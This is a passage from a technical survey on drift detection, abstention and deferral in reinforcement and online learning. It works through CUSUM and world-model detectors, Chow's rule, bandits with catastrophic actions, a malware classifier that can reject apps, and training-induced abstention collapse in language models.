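Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, checked the first case in simulation. They changed only the rewards, and all fifteen of their detectors gave exactly the same scores as before. None of the detectors receives rewards, so this result was certain in advance. A CUSUM test that did receive them detected the drift, with an AUROC that rose from 0.51 for the weakest drift to 0.96 for the strongest. (AUROC is the probability that a random score from the changed data is higher than a random score from normal data, so 0.5 is no better than chance.)

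If the learner updates its policy in response to the new rewards, it may reach unfamiliar states and the error may rise. But by then the learner has responded to the drift. The change in the learner's behaviour triggers the alarm, and a policy update for any other reason could trigger it too.

### When a reward predictor's loss is misleading

A reward predictor avoids this problem, but drift can still leave the size of its error unchanged. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024) proves that a model's error rate or mean squared error can stay the same while the correct answers change. For example, if a model predicts a completion rate of 0.5 for comedies, its squared error is always 0.25 because each outcome is 0 or 1, even if the true rate rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

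The signed error reveals this change because its average moves from −0.2 to 0.2. But signed errors can cancel across actions. If the reward for comedies falls by 0.3, the reward for documentaries rises by 0.3 and the service shows both equally often, the overall average stays at zero. The service can test each genre separately, but each test then takes about twice as long to collect the same amount of evidence.

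Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, study the usual practice of testing a model on each new example before training on it. An increase in a fixed model's expected loss does imply that the data distribution has changed. But it doesn't imply that a different model would do better, because

$$\text{model's loss} = \text{lowest achievable loss} + \text{model's excess loss}.$$

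Retraining can remove only the excess loss. If users become more erratic, the lowest achievable loss rises, and the alarm may sound even though the model is still the best available. Loss can also fall while the model becomes outdated. Suppose a model correctly predicts a completion rate of 0.6, and the rate then rises to 0.8. Its squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.20, because outcomes become more predictable as the rate approaches 1. Yet the prediction is now 0.2 too low, and an updated model would have an error of 0.16.

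Hinder and colleagues prove when a rise in loss reliably indicates that a model is no longer optimal. If the lowest achievable loss has not fallen, a model that is no longer optimal must have a higher loss than before. If the lowest achievable loss has not risen, a higher loss means that the model is no longer optimal. Both conclusions hold when the lowest achievable loss is constant, but a learner rarely knows whether it is.

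They also tested eight types of model on eleven datasets, adding either real or virtual drift. Both kinds reduced accuracy in almost every combination, so a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the correct answers have changed or only the inputs.

Virtual drift can also matter when the model is too simple. Suppose a user likes comedies on weekday evenings and weekend mornings, and documentaries at other times. A linear rule cannot represent this whole pattern. It can fit the weekdays by showing comedies in the evening, but if the user starts watching only at weekends, the best linear rule shows them in the morning instead. The learner then needs a new rule even though her tastes haven't changed. A more flexible model, such as a decision tree, could have learned both parts of the pattern.

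### A baseline that follows the drift

Many detectors continually update their baseline for normal error so that harmless changes don't keep setting off alarms. If the error rises steadily, the baseline rises with it. As with the constant-step tracker, a baseline that moves a fraction λ of the way to each new error lags by δ/λ when the error rises by δ per round.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the error's noise. With δ = 0.01σ and λ = 0.05, the error rises by 10σ over 1,000 rounds but stays only 0.2σ above the baseline. The CUSUM test in the previous section had an allowance of 0.5σ, so its sum falls by 0.3σ a round on average, and without noise it never raises an alarm.

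With noise, a random run of large errors eventually triggers an alarm. According to the approximation in the previous section, this takes about 200 rounds on average, compared with 940 when nothing has changed. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would come by about round 82 even without noise.

The noise-free test misses drift whenever δ is below λ times the allowance, which is 0.025σ per round in this example. A slower baseline can detect this drift. With λ = 0.01, the detector raises an alarm at about round 117, but it also takes longer to adjust to a harmless change. Adding a second, fixed baseline, such as the frozen copy of the reward model suggested in the previous section, would avoid this trade-off.

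The Page–Hinkley test doesn't absorb a steady rise in this way, because each new observation counts for less in its running mean as the record grows. If the rise starts at the first observation, the mean increases half as fast as the observations, so the gap between them keeps growing.

Drift that repeats can also escape detection. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) proves that a detector comparing two adjacent sliding windows misses any change that repeats with a period equal to the window length. This can be useful when the repeating change is harmless. In pressure data from a water network, a detector with one-day windows flagged the weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly flagged a leak.

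### The boiling frog experiments

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested how fast an agent's observations must drift before the drift shows up in a world model's error.

Hong trained agents to control four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, then trained a world model for each robot. Each test episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an error to the robot's velocity readings. In linear drift, the error grew by a fixed amount at every step. In sinusoidal drift, it oscillated around zero, completing a cycle every 100 steps.

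Hong compared three families of detectors:

- **Z-score detectors** compare a moving average of the world model's error with its level before the drift.
- **Variance detectors** look for unusually variable errors over 50 steps.
- **Percentile detectors** look for individual errors that are larger than 95% or 99% of the normal ones.

Over a narrow range of speeds, all three went from almost never detecting linear drift to almost always detecting it. The table gives the range of thresholds for different settings of the z-score detector.

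| Robot | World model's normal error | Threshold, drift per step | Did it fall before the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | No |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | Yes |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | To a lesser extent |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | No |

The accuracy of the world model did not predict the threshold. Hopper had the smallest normal error and the highest threshold. Hong also varied the model's hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 units. For HalfCheetah, widening them reduced the normal error from 0.254 to 0.145 but hardly changed the thresholds. Hong attributes this to the z-score measuring drift relative to normal variation, which also shrinks when the model becomes more accurate.

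For a given robot, the threshold rose as a power of the z-score the detector required and of the number of consecutive steps that score had to last. Separate formulas for each robot fitted three of the four well, with R² between 0.89 and 0.97, but a single formula for all four had an R² of only 0.45. An engineer would therefore have to measure the threshold for each new system.

In these tests, the error under slow drift stayed within its normal range until the episode ended. Hong describes this drift as "absorbed", but the baseline was fixed before the drift began and did not adapt to it. At a drift of 0.0003 per step, the readings are off by 0.21 after 700 steps. A slower drift would probably become detectable in a longer episode, so the thresholds depend on episode length.

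### Swings that went undetected and falls that came first

None of the detectors found the sinusoidal drift at any strength. Hong argues that positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle, leaving no information to detect. This doesn't explain the result, because the world model's error is squared, so deviations in both directions increase it. A detector that uses individual errors also doesn't average over the cycle.

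The size of the drift may explain more. In one comparison at a strength of 0.01, linear drift had moved the readings by 7 by the end of the episode, while sinusoidal drift never moved them by more than 0.01. The linear drift raised the power of the error signal to about 200 times its normal level, and the sinusoidal drift left it near normal. Even the strongest sinusoidal drift moved the readings by only 0.5.

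Drift size cannot explain all of these results, though. For Ant, the thresholds in the table correspond to total movements of 0.07 to 0.7, so some detectors should have caught swings of 0.5. The Walker2d detectors raised alarms in 12–44% of episodes with almost no drift, yet Hong reports detection rates close to zero under sinusoidal drift. The claim that periodic drift is fundamentally undetectable therefore needs independent replication.

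Hopper, a one-legged robot, often fell under moderate drift before any detector raised an alarm. With a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hong calls this "collapse before awareness". Even with almost no drift, Hopper fell in about half the episodes, so it was already fragile.

The experiments changed observations but not rewards. Hong's world models don't predict rewards, so they would miss pure reward drift at any speed. The comparison with noise still applies to a model that predicts rewards. If the reward changes slowly, the model's error can stay within its normal range for a long time, so how slow a drift the learner can detect depends on the length of its record.

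The example of sudden collapse applies less well to reward drift. A robot that misreads its own speed can fall within a second, even if the readings have changed very little. A small change in rewards doesn't affect the robot's movement if the policy stays the same. A stale policy loses at most twice the largest change in reward at each step (see the second section), so a drift too small to detect does little damage per step. The losses can still add up if the drift goes undetected for a long time.

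### Gradual drift in the dynamics

Mittag and colleagues compared detectors under gradual changes in how a simulated environment responds to actions. They multiplied each change of state by a factor that rose from 1 to as much as 2.5, then stayed there. The rise took 200 steps in LunarLander and Acrobot, two simple control tasks, and 400 steps in a small version of the video game Breakout. In the abrupt version, the factor jumped at once.

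A world model's error often rises during a normal episode, for example as a spacecraft approaches the ground. A detector that compares later steps with earlier ones, as in designs like Hong's, can wrongly flag this rise as drift. When Mittag and colleagues tested their fifteen detectors on episodes with no change, eight still appeared to detect one. To avoid this problem, they compared each score from a drifting episode with the score at the same step of a normal episode that used the same random seed.

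The table gives the AUROC from these matched comparisons, averaged over five drift strengths and ten trained policies. Results for abrupt changes are in brackets.

| Detector | LunarLander | Acrobot | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reconstruction | 0.633 (0.686) | 0.798 (0.868) | 0.759 (0.833) |
| State autoencoder | 0.552 (0.589) | 0.524 (0.539) | 0.746 (0.812) |
| Probabilistic ensemble | 0.729 (0.790) | 0.894 (0.948) | 0.667 (0.727) |
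| CUSUM on the states | 0.501 (0.490) | 0.428 (0.414) | 0.610 (0.629) |

Forward reconstruction predicts the next state from the current state and action. The probabilistic ensemble does the same with several models, each of which predicts a range of possible next states. Both did much better than the autoencoder in LunarLander and Acrobot, where individual states still looked plausible but the transitions between them had changed. In Breakout, each observation combines four successive frames, which may have let the autoencoder detect abnormal motion.

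The first three detectors all did worse under gradual drift than after an abrupt change. Some of this difference was inevitable, because the factor started close to normal and was still rising for 60% of the steps after the drift began. The gradual and abrupt drifts were also not exactly matched in strength. The three robot tasks, which included HalfCheetah and Ant, have no results for gradual drift because strong versions of it made the simulations unstable.

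Mittag and colleagues designed a detector, ACTI, which compares how well one model predicts the next state with how well another recovers the previous one. It showed no clear advantage over a forward model alone, and they recommend the simpler version. Most of the benefit came from adjusting for the normal error at each step and averaging scores over time. In tests of four other faults, averaging over 20 steps instead of using single scores raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but delayed alarms by about four steps. For weak changes, how a detector processes errors can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

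### How one missed change hides the next

A missed change can also make later changes harder to detect. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) calls this "endogenous confounding" because the learner causes it by failing to discard old data.

Suppose a film's completion rate is 0.4 for 100 rounds and 0.6 for the next 100, and the learner misses the rise. Its average over the 200 rounds is 0.5. If the rate then falls to 0.45, the new data differ from this average by only 0.05, instead of the 0.15 they would have differed by if the learner had detected the rise and discarded the earlier data. Detecting the fall therefore takes about nine times as much data. The learner may miss this change too, and its average would then include outdated data from both earlier rates.

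Their algorithm, Anytime Tracking CUSUM, estimates a mean that changes suddenly at unknown times. It uses the average of all observations since its last restart as its estimate. At each round, it considers every way to split those observations into an earlier group of $n_1$ and a later group of $n_2$, and computes

$$D = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}}\;\bigl|\text{earlier mean} - \text{later mean}\bigr|.$$

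If the largest value of $D$ exceeds a threshold, the algorithm discards its old data and starts again. The threshold rises slowly with time so that the expected number of false alarms over the whole run stays below a chosen limit. The algorithm requires a bound on the noise, but not the number of changes or the length of the run.

The test is conservative and needs many observations to detect a small change. Suppose each observation is 0 or 1, the learner allows an average of 0.05 false alarms, and it has not yet restarted. With 100 observations on each side of a change, the two means must differ by about 0.45 to trigger a restart. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 650 observations on each side.

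Gafni and colleagues argue that the learner should ignore small or short-lived changes, because restarting also adds error. After a restart, the learner's expected squared error is σ² with one observation, σ²/2 with two, σ²/3 with three, and so on, which adds up to about 6.8σ² over 500 rounds. Suppose instead that the mean moves by 0.1σ and the learner keeps its average, which was accurate before the change. The change then adds at most 0.01σ² of squared error per round, or 5σ² over 500 rounds. The learner would therefore do worse by discarding all its data, even if it detected the change immediately and with certainty.

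Confounding does limited harm for the same reason. In the film example, the contaminated average hid most of the fall to 0.45, but it was only 0.05 from the new rate. Gafni and colleagues prove that the evidence lost to old data grows at most logarithmically with the time since the last restart. With $S$ changes in $T$ rounds, the total squared error is at most of order $\sigma^2(S+1)\log T + M^2S$, where $M$ is the largest difference between any two means. No algorithm can guarantee a lower order than $\sigma^2(S+1)\log(T/(S+1))$.

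In a simulated example with five changes, the algorithm missed the second and third but detected a later one. On records of computer use at Amazon's cloud service, it had a lower total error than both a sliding window and a discounted average.

These guarantees cover only sudden changes, and Gafni and colleagues leave gradual drift to future work. If the mean instead rose by 0.001σ every round, the algorithm would first restart after about 930 rounds, ignoring noise and with the same limit on false alarms. By then its estimate would be almost 0.5σ too low. For the same drift, the best constant step in the second section kept the typical error near 0.11σ, although choosing that step required knowing the drift rate. Waiting for clear evidence of a change before restarting works well if the mean then stays constant, but under steady drift the new estimate immediately starts to go out of date.

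## When should a learner abstain, and how should the rule change with drift?

Detectors can miss slow drift for a long time, so a learner may need to stop answering before they detect it. Abstention means declining to predict or act, at a stated loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and $c$ for abstaining. If an answer has a probability $e$ of being wrong, its expected loss is $e$, so the learner should abstain when $e > c$. This is Chow's rule, which Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trace to a 1970 paper by Chow.

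Che and colleagues use an equivalent scoring scheme, with 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining if the probability of being right exceeds λ/(1+λ), which corresponds to $c = 1/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 4, $c$ is 0.2 and the learner should answer only if it is more than 80% sure.

### How long does an error estimate last?

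Chow's rule depends on the learner's current error, but under drift the learner only knows its error at the last check. If the error was $e$ then and can rise by at most δ per round, it is at most $e + k\delta$ after $k$ rounds. The learner can safely keep answering for

$$\frac{c - e}{\delta} \text{ rounds.}$$

With $e = 0.05$, $c = 0.2$ and δ = 0.001, this is 150 rounds.

The safe period is shorter in practice because the learner has to estimate $e$. Suppose it made 5 mistakes in its last 100 answers. The 95% upper confidence limit on its average error over those rounds is about 0.10. Those answers are about 50 rounds old on average, so the error may have risen by another 0.05. The safe period is then about 50 rounds instead of 150.

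But the formula assumes that the error rises as fast as it can. If the error instead moved up or down by 0.001 at random each round, its typical distance from where it started would reach 0.15 only after about 22,500 rounds. A learner that always assumes the worst case will often abstain when its answers are still good.

The error usually differs between situations, and so does the safe period. Suppose the errors at the last check were spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and each can rise by 0.001 a round. With $c = 0.2$, the learner initially answers in half of all situations. After 100 rounds without new information, it should answer only where the error was below 0.1, which is a quarter of them. After 200 rounds, it should not answer at all. The share of situations in which a learner answers, called its coverage, shrinks under drift unless the learner gets new information.

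Drift can also change $c$, the loss from abstaining. If the film service abstains by showing a list of popular films, $c$ depends on how much the user likes that list. If $c$ can fall by 0.0005 a round while the error rises by 0.001, the gap between them closes by up to 0.0015 a round, and the safe period falls from 150 rounds to 100. A rise in $c$ would lengthen it. The learner therefore has to monitor $c$ as well as its own error.

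### When abstaining cuts off the answers

A learner that sees the correct answer after each prediction can keep updating its error estimate. If it stops receiving answers when it abstains, its upper bound on the error rises every round, so it will abstain forever, even if its actual error stays at 0.05.

To recover, the learner has to test itself by answering occasionally. Under drift, a burst of tests gives a much more current estimate than the same number spread out. Suppose the learner's true error is 0.5, so that each test adds 0.3 more loss than abstaining. If it tests itself once every 20 rounds, the extra loss is 0.015 a round, but collecting 100 answers takes 2,000 rounds. With δ = 0.001, the error could cross its whole range in half that time. If the learner instead answers 100 times in a row, the tests add 30 in total, and the results are about 50 rounds old on average when it finishes.

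These costs disappear if the answers arrive anyway. A weather forecaster who declines to predict rain still finds out whether it rained.

### Abstaining when hypotheses disagree

A learner can also abstain without estimating its error, by keeping every hypothesis that fits the data and answering only when they all agree. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) calls the inputs on which these hypotheses differ the disagreement region.

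Suppose again that a user finishes a film only if she starts it before some cut-off hour. She finished one she started at 9 p.m. and abandoned one she started at 11 p.m. The cut-off must lie between those times, so the learner abstains between 9 and 11 and is always right otherwise.

Drift widens this region. Suppose the cut-off can move by one minute a day, and that the user finished the 9 p.m. film 30 days ago and abandoned the 11 p.m. film 10 days ago. The cut-off could now be anywhere from 8:30 to 11:10 p.m., so the learner should abstain on films between those times. Without new data, the region grows by two minutes a day.

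When labels are noisy, there may be no hypothesis that fits all the data, so practical methods use rougher signs of disagreement. *Improving the Prediction Cost of Drift Handling Algorithms by Abstaining* (Loeffel, Lemaire and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to models that predict a number, such as tomorrow's share price. A prediction counts as right if it is within a tolerance ε of the true value. The penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0.5 for abstaining.

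One method estimates the prediction's error in seven ways. One estimate is the average squared error on the last 10 observations. Two measure how much the prediction differs among 10 versions of the model trained on different subsets of the data. The other four measure how much the prediction changes when the input or the latest training label changes slightly. The model answers only if most of the seven estimates are below a threshold based on ε. When it abstains, it still learns from the true value.

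Loeffel and colleagues tested four learning algorithms on synthetic streams with sudden, gradual, local and global drift. When ε was small, abstention lowered the total cost on most streams. On one stream with a single sudden drift, it cut the cost by 43% for one algorithm but by only 3% for another. When ε was large, the models rarely abstained and the cost hardly changed.

The measure of success was the change in cost, which doesn't show how often a model still answered. A model that misses the tolerance 88% of the time could also cut its cost by 43% by always abstaining. The benefit of abstaining did not closely follow the drift. On one stream, abstention helped well before the only drift. On another, it made no difference for about 150 observations after a drift.

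Loeffel and colleagues consider only abstention costs of up to 0.5, arguing that the best possible predictor would never abstain at a higher cost. This holds for yes-or-no questions, where the likelier answer is wrong at most half the time, but not for numerical predictions. For example, if the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and a prediction must be within ε = 0.1 of it to count as correct, even the best prediction is wrong 80% of the time, so abstaining at a cost of 0.6 would be worthwhile.

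### Strange inputs with a fixed target

Abstaining whenever the hypotheses disagree can be far too cautious. Suppose a user will finish exactly one film in a catalogue of 100,000, and each hypothesis predicts a different film. After she has left 50,000 films unfinished, the remaining hypotheses still disagree about every film she hasn't tried, because one predicts she will finish it and the rest predict she won't. The learner would abstain on every new film, although always predicting "no" would cause only one mistake.

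*Tight Mistake–Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a learner that abstains only if both possible labels would leave a large set of hypotheses. Otherwise the learner predicts the label that would leave the larger set. In the film example, "yes" would leave only one hypothesis, so the learner predicts "no".

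Their setting is a stream that mixes ordinary inputs, drawn from a fixed distribution, with inputs injected by an adversary. The learner can't tell which are which. Mistakes count on all inputs, but abstentions count only on ordinary ones. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it can measure the size of a set $V$ of hypotheses by

$$\Theta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V),$$

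where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\rho_k(V)$ is the probability that the hypotheses in $V$ can label $k$ new ordinary inputs in every possible combination. The weight β controls how readily the learner abstains.

Each mistake reduces Θ by at least a quarter. Since Θ starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, the learner makes at most $d\log(1+\beta)/\log(4/3)$ mistakes. Over $T$ rounds, it abstains on at most $2T/\beta$ ordinary inputs on average. For $d = 1$, $T$ = 100,000 and β = $T$, it makes at most 40 mistakes and abstains unnecessarily at most twice on average.

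If the learner doesn't know the distribution, it must trade off mistakes against unnecessary abstentions. When the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, Blanchard and colleagues achieve about $T^\alpha$ mistakes and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ unnecessary abstentions for any chosen $\alpha$ from 0 up to 1, ignoring constants. They prove that no algorithm can do better in general. With $T = 100{,}000$, $d = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, both numbers are about 316. Yu and Blanchard's earlier algorithm guaranteed only about 5,600 of each at its most balanced setting, before logarithmic factors. The new guarantee also holds, up to constants, if the learner never sees the labels of inputs on which it abstains.

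None of this applies directly to a drifting target. Injected inputs can be strange, but a single fixed rule determines all their labels, so old labels stay correct and the learner never discards the true hypothesis. If the target drifts, the hypothesis that is right today may contradict last month's labels, so the learner may already have discarded it. A learner with a drifting target also incurs a loss of $c$ every time it abstains, whereas abstaining on injected inputs incurs no loss.

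### When a single mistake can be catastrophic

So far, each mistake has added at most 1 to the loss. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study problems where one bad action can do enormous damage. In each round, the learner sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. To make learning possible, they assume that committing has a positive reward on the most familiar input, which they place at the origin, and that the expected reward differs between two inputs by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

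Standard bandit algorithms try every action early on, but Liaw and Plaut prove that if very distant inputs are common enough, any algorithm that always commits in the first round, rather than abstaining, can have infinite expected regret. Even with the option to abstain, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret approaches zero if every input lies at a distance of $T$ from the origin. In that case, one test could lose about $LT$ in reward, while always abstaining could forgo a reward of 1 in each of $T$ rounds.

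Their algorithm commits only within a trusted region, a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin. It divides the region into small cells and records the average reward in each. If the average is negative even after adding allowances for noise and for differences within the cell, the algorithm abstains in that cell for good. With $n$-dimensional inputs and noise of variance σ², the expected regret is at most of order

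$$(L + \sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\Pr(\text{input lies at least } \ln T \text{ from the origin}).$$

The first term accounts for learning inside the region, and the second accounts for the rewards missed outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret per round approaches zero as $T$ grows, but this can take a long time. A learner that always abstains has a regret of at most $T$. With one-dimensional inputs, $L + \sigma^2 = 1$ and no other constants, the first term alone exceeds $T$ until $T$ reaches about 24 million.

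The proof assumes that inputs are independent draws from one distribution and that the reward function never changes. Liaw and Plaut leave drifting processes to future work. If rewards drift, a closed cell may become profitable without the learner noticing. An open cell can become harmful while its average reward is still positive. Suppose a cell earns 0.5 in each of 1,000 rounds and then its reward turns negative. The average stays above zero until the learner has lost 500, whether it loses 0.5 a round for 1,000 rounds or 5 a round for 100.

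A limit on the drift rate would help with both problems. The learner could discard old rewards and occasionally retest closed cells, because the limit would bound the loss from a test. For example, if a cell's reward was −0.2 and can move by at most 0.001 a round, it can't reach 0 for 200 rounds, so there is no point in retesting the cell before then. After 200 rounds, the reward could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0. If −0.4 would be acceptable, the learner can test the cell.

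### A malware classifier that can reject

In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that learns when to abstain. It labels each Android app as malicious or harmless, or abstains so that a person can examine the app. The data come from two collections, Transcendent (259,230 apps from 2014–2018) and Hypercube (159,839 apps from 2021–2023). About 10% of the apps are malware. McFadden and colleagues trained on the first year of each collection and tested on the later years, when both malware and harmless apps had changed.

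They use reinforcement learning, with one app per episode. A correct label earns a positive reward and a wrong one an equally large penalty, and both are larger for malware and for more recent apps. The reward for rejecting an app depends on the label the classifier would otherwise have chosen. Rejection incurs a penalty of 10 times the missed reward if that label was right, and earns a tenth of the avoided penalty if it was wrong. Each rejection can also carry a fixed penalty.

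The table shows how the scores and rejections changed as these parts were added. Each score is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the test months on a scale of 0 to 100. The number of rejections a month is in brackets. Drebin describes an app with 10,000 features, and Ramda uses 379.

| Data and features | Reject action only | Outcome of rejection rewarded | Fixed cost of 0.1 added |
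|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube, Drebin | 60.4 (0) | 64.6 (80) | 67.4 (53) |
| Hypercube, Ramda | 45.2 (0) | 51.3 (655) | 53.8 (630) |
| Transcendent, Drebin | 59.3 (0) | 60.8 (237) | 61.1 (242) |
| Transcendent, Ramda | 50.8 (0) | 56.1 (585) | 55.4 (592) |

The classifier never rejected an app until rejection had its own reward. If rejection earned zero before then, Chow's rule explains why. The two labels have opposite rewards, so one of them always has an expected reward of at least zero, and rejecting can't do better.

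It is harder to explain why the full reward led to any rejections. Suppose the classifier's preferred label would earn $R$. The opposite label would earn $-R$. If $R$ is positive, rejection earns $-10R$, which is worse than $-R$. If $R$ is negative, rejection earns only a tenth of what the opposite label would. A classifier that maximized this reward perfectly would therefore never reject an app. The rejections may be a product of imperfect training, or the code may differ from the printed formula. (The formula also subtracts a negative cost, which would make it a bonus, although McFadden and colleagues describe it as a cost.)

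Even so, rejection worked well in practice. Without retraining, the classifier beat the best of three standard classifiers in 11 of 12 settings when they could all reject the same number of apps. Its lead averaged 18.7 points, but was about 33 with the Ramda features, where the standard classifiers did very badly, and about 4 with the Drebin features.

Because a person labels the rejected apps, abstaining can also provide new training data instead of cutting off information, so a high penalty for rejection can slow adaptation. On Transcendent with Drebin features, the classifier retrained only on apps it had rejected. When the fixed penalty rose from 0 to 1, rejections fell from 16 to 3 a month and the score fell from 62.0 to 53.7. Adding other uncertain apps to reach 400 labels a month raised the score to between 72 and 75. But the best standard classifier scored 7 to 11 points higher with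 the same number of labels.

### How training can collapse into constant abstention

Training can also produce too much abstention. Che and colleagues study language models that learn from the scoring scheme described earlier, where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers a question with probability $p$, which depends on an adjustable number $v$ through $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. If its answer is right with probability $q$, answering earns $m = q - \lambda(1-q)$ on average. Training usually includes a penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model, whose value of $v$ was $v_0$. The slope of the training objective with respect to $v$ is then

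$$p(1-p)\,\bigl[m - \beta(v - v_0)\bigr].$$

When $p$ is close to zero, the factor $p(1-p)$ makes the whole slope close to zero. The reward for answering and the penalty that should pull the model back to its original behaviour then have almost no effect.

Because questions share parameters, training can make the model abstain even on questions it knows. If every question had its own $v$, the model would still learn to answer those questions. Suppose λ = 4 and the model is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Answering earns an average of 0.75 on the easy questions and −3 on the hard ones, or −1.125 overall. Training can quickly raise this average towards zero by making the model less likely to answer anything. The rising reward looks like progress, even though the model stops answering questions it knows.

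Che and colleagues prove that this happens under certain conditions, including that answering everything loses points on average and that a limited set of shared parameters controls abstention. They also tested this with trivia questions on Qwen2.5, an openly available language model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the median probability of answering across 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. The collapse didn't occur when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, but recovered after more than 6,000.

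Some training methods also change the penalty by accident. They sample a group of responses to each question, subtract the group's average reward and divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only one response in a group is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the division keeps only the sign of that answer's reward, not its size. A penalty of 4 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so training encourages the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, rather than more than 80% sure.

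The proposed fix makes the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The operator applies Chow's rule only when the model is in use. If the reported confidence is $r$, the model earns $1 - (1-r)^2$ for a right answer and $1 - r^2$ for a wrong one, so its expected score is highest when $r$ equals its estimated probability of being right. With this score alone, a model could get close to the maximum by giving answers that are almost certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence, so right answers also earn a bonus greater than 1.

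With this training, the smaller model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. Che and colleagues tested only one family of models, on questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. They also read the confidence from the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

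The repair is especially useful if the cost of abstaining drifts, because the operator can change the threshold without retraining the model. It doesn't keep the model's confidence accurate when the right answers change. Drift could also make a model collapse if it trains on the older scheme while in use. With λ = 4, a model that answers everything loses points once its average accuracy falls below 80%.

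### From an alarm to an action

A system that detects drift has options besides abstaining. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) propose Drift2Act, a controller that chooses among several responses. In their units, the cost is 0.3 for abstaining, 0.05 for a new label, 1.5 for returning to an earlier model and 12 for retraining.

The controller monitors the model's inputs, uncertainty and calibration to estimate the type of drift. It also requests labels for a random sample of recent inputs and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds 0.2, the system abstains and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier model. Otherwise, it can keep answering and make adjustments that use fewer resources.

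By a standard bound, if 5% of the sampled answers are wrong, about 67 labels are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error is below 0.2. These labels would cost about 3.3 units, as much as abstaining 11 times. More labels are needed if the limit has to hold at every step. The labels in the experiments also arrived 50 steps late. At a drift rate of 0.001, the error could rise by another 0.05 in that time, so a safe threshold would have to be lower.

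Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on three streams. The table shows the results for medical images from a succession of hospitals.

| System | Total cost | Safety violations | Detection delay | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 22 | 210 |
| Abstain when uncertain | 9.8 | 14 | 24 | 160 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 35 | 96 |
| Controller without the error limit | 18.7 | 7 | 19 | 98 |
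| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 20 | 62 |

The full controller detected drift no sooner than the version without the error limit, so its advantage came from what it did after detection. It also had no violations on a synthetic stream that included gradual changes in the right answers. But these results leave out false alarms and coverage. Coverage matters because a system could avoid violations by abstaining on everything.

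False alarms can easily add more loss than detection delay does. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm about every 940 rounds and detects a real change after 10, as in the earlier CUSUM example, and the learner abstains for 100 rounds after each alarm. With a normal error of 0.05 and $c = 0.2$, each false alarm adds 15 to the loss, or 0.016 a round. If a real change raises the error to 0.5, a delay of 10 rounds adds only 3, or 0.0003 a round if such a change happens every 10,000 rounds. A higher threshold that made false alarms ten times rarer would lengthen the delay by about 5 rounds but cut the combined added loss from about 0.016 to 0.002 a round.

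A short delay matters even less when drift is gradual. If the error starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.001 a round, answering remains better than abstaining for 150 rounds, so an alarm within that time is early enough. An alarm after 250 rounds would come 100 rounds too late and add about 5 to the total loss.

Drift2Act combines detection with abstention, but it doesn't use reconstruction error, and it is tested on classification rather than a drifting reward. The experiments covered here test reconstruction-error detection and adaptive abstention separately. A method that combined them would need to assume a link between the reconstruction error and the learner's mistakes. When only the reward drifts, no such link exists for a model that never receives the reward. An alarm from such a model could be a reason to abstain early, but the lack of an alarm would not justify answering beyond the 150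 rounds.

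## When does deferring to a human or another expert help?

A system that abstains can either leave a case undecided or defer it to an expert. When it defers, the fixed loss $c$ in Chow's rule becomes the expert's chance of error plus any fee. The system should therefore defer when the expert's chance of being right, minus the fee, exceeds its own.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, while an expert's accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 75% during a shift. If consulting the expert carries no penalty, the system should defer for the first two-thirds of the shift and then use the model's answers. It would be right 83.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% if it always deferred and 80% if it never did. If each consultation carries a penalty one-twentieth as large as that for a wrong answer, the system should stop deferring after the first third.

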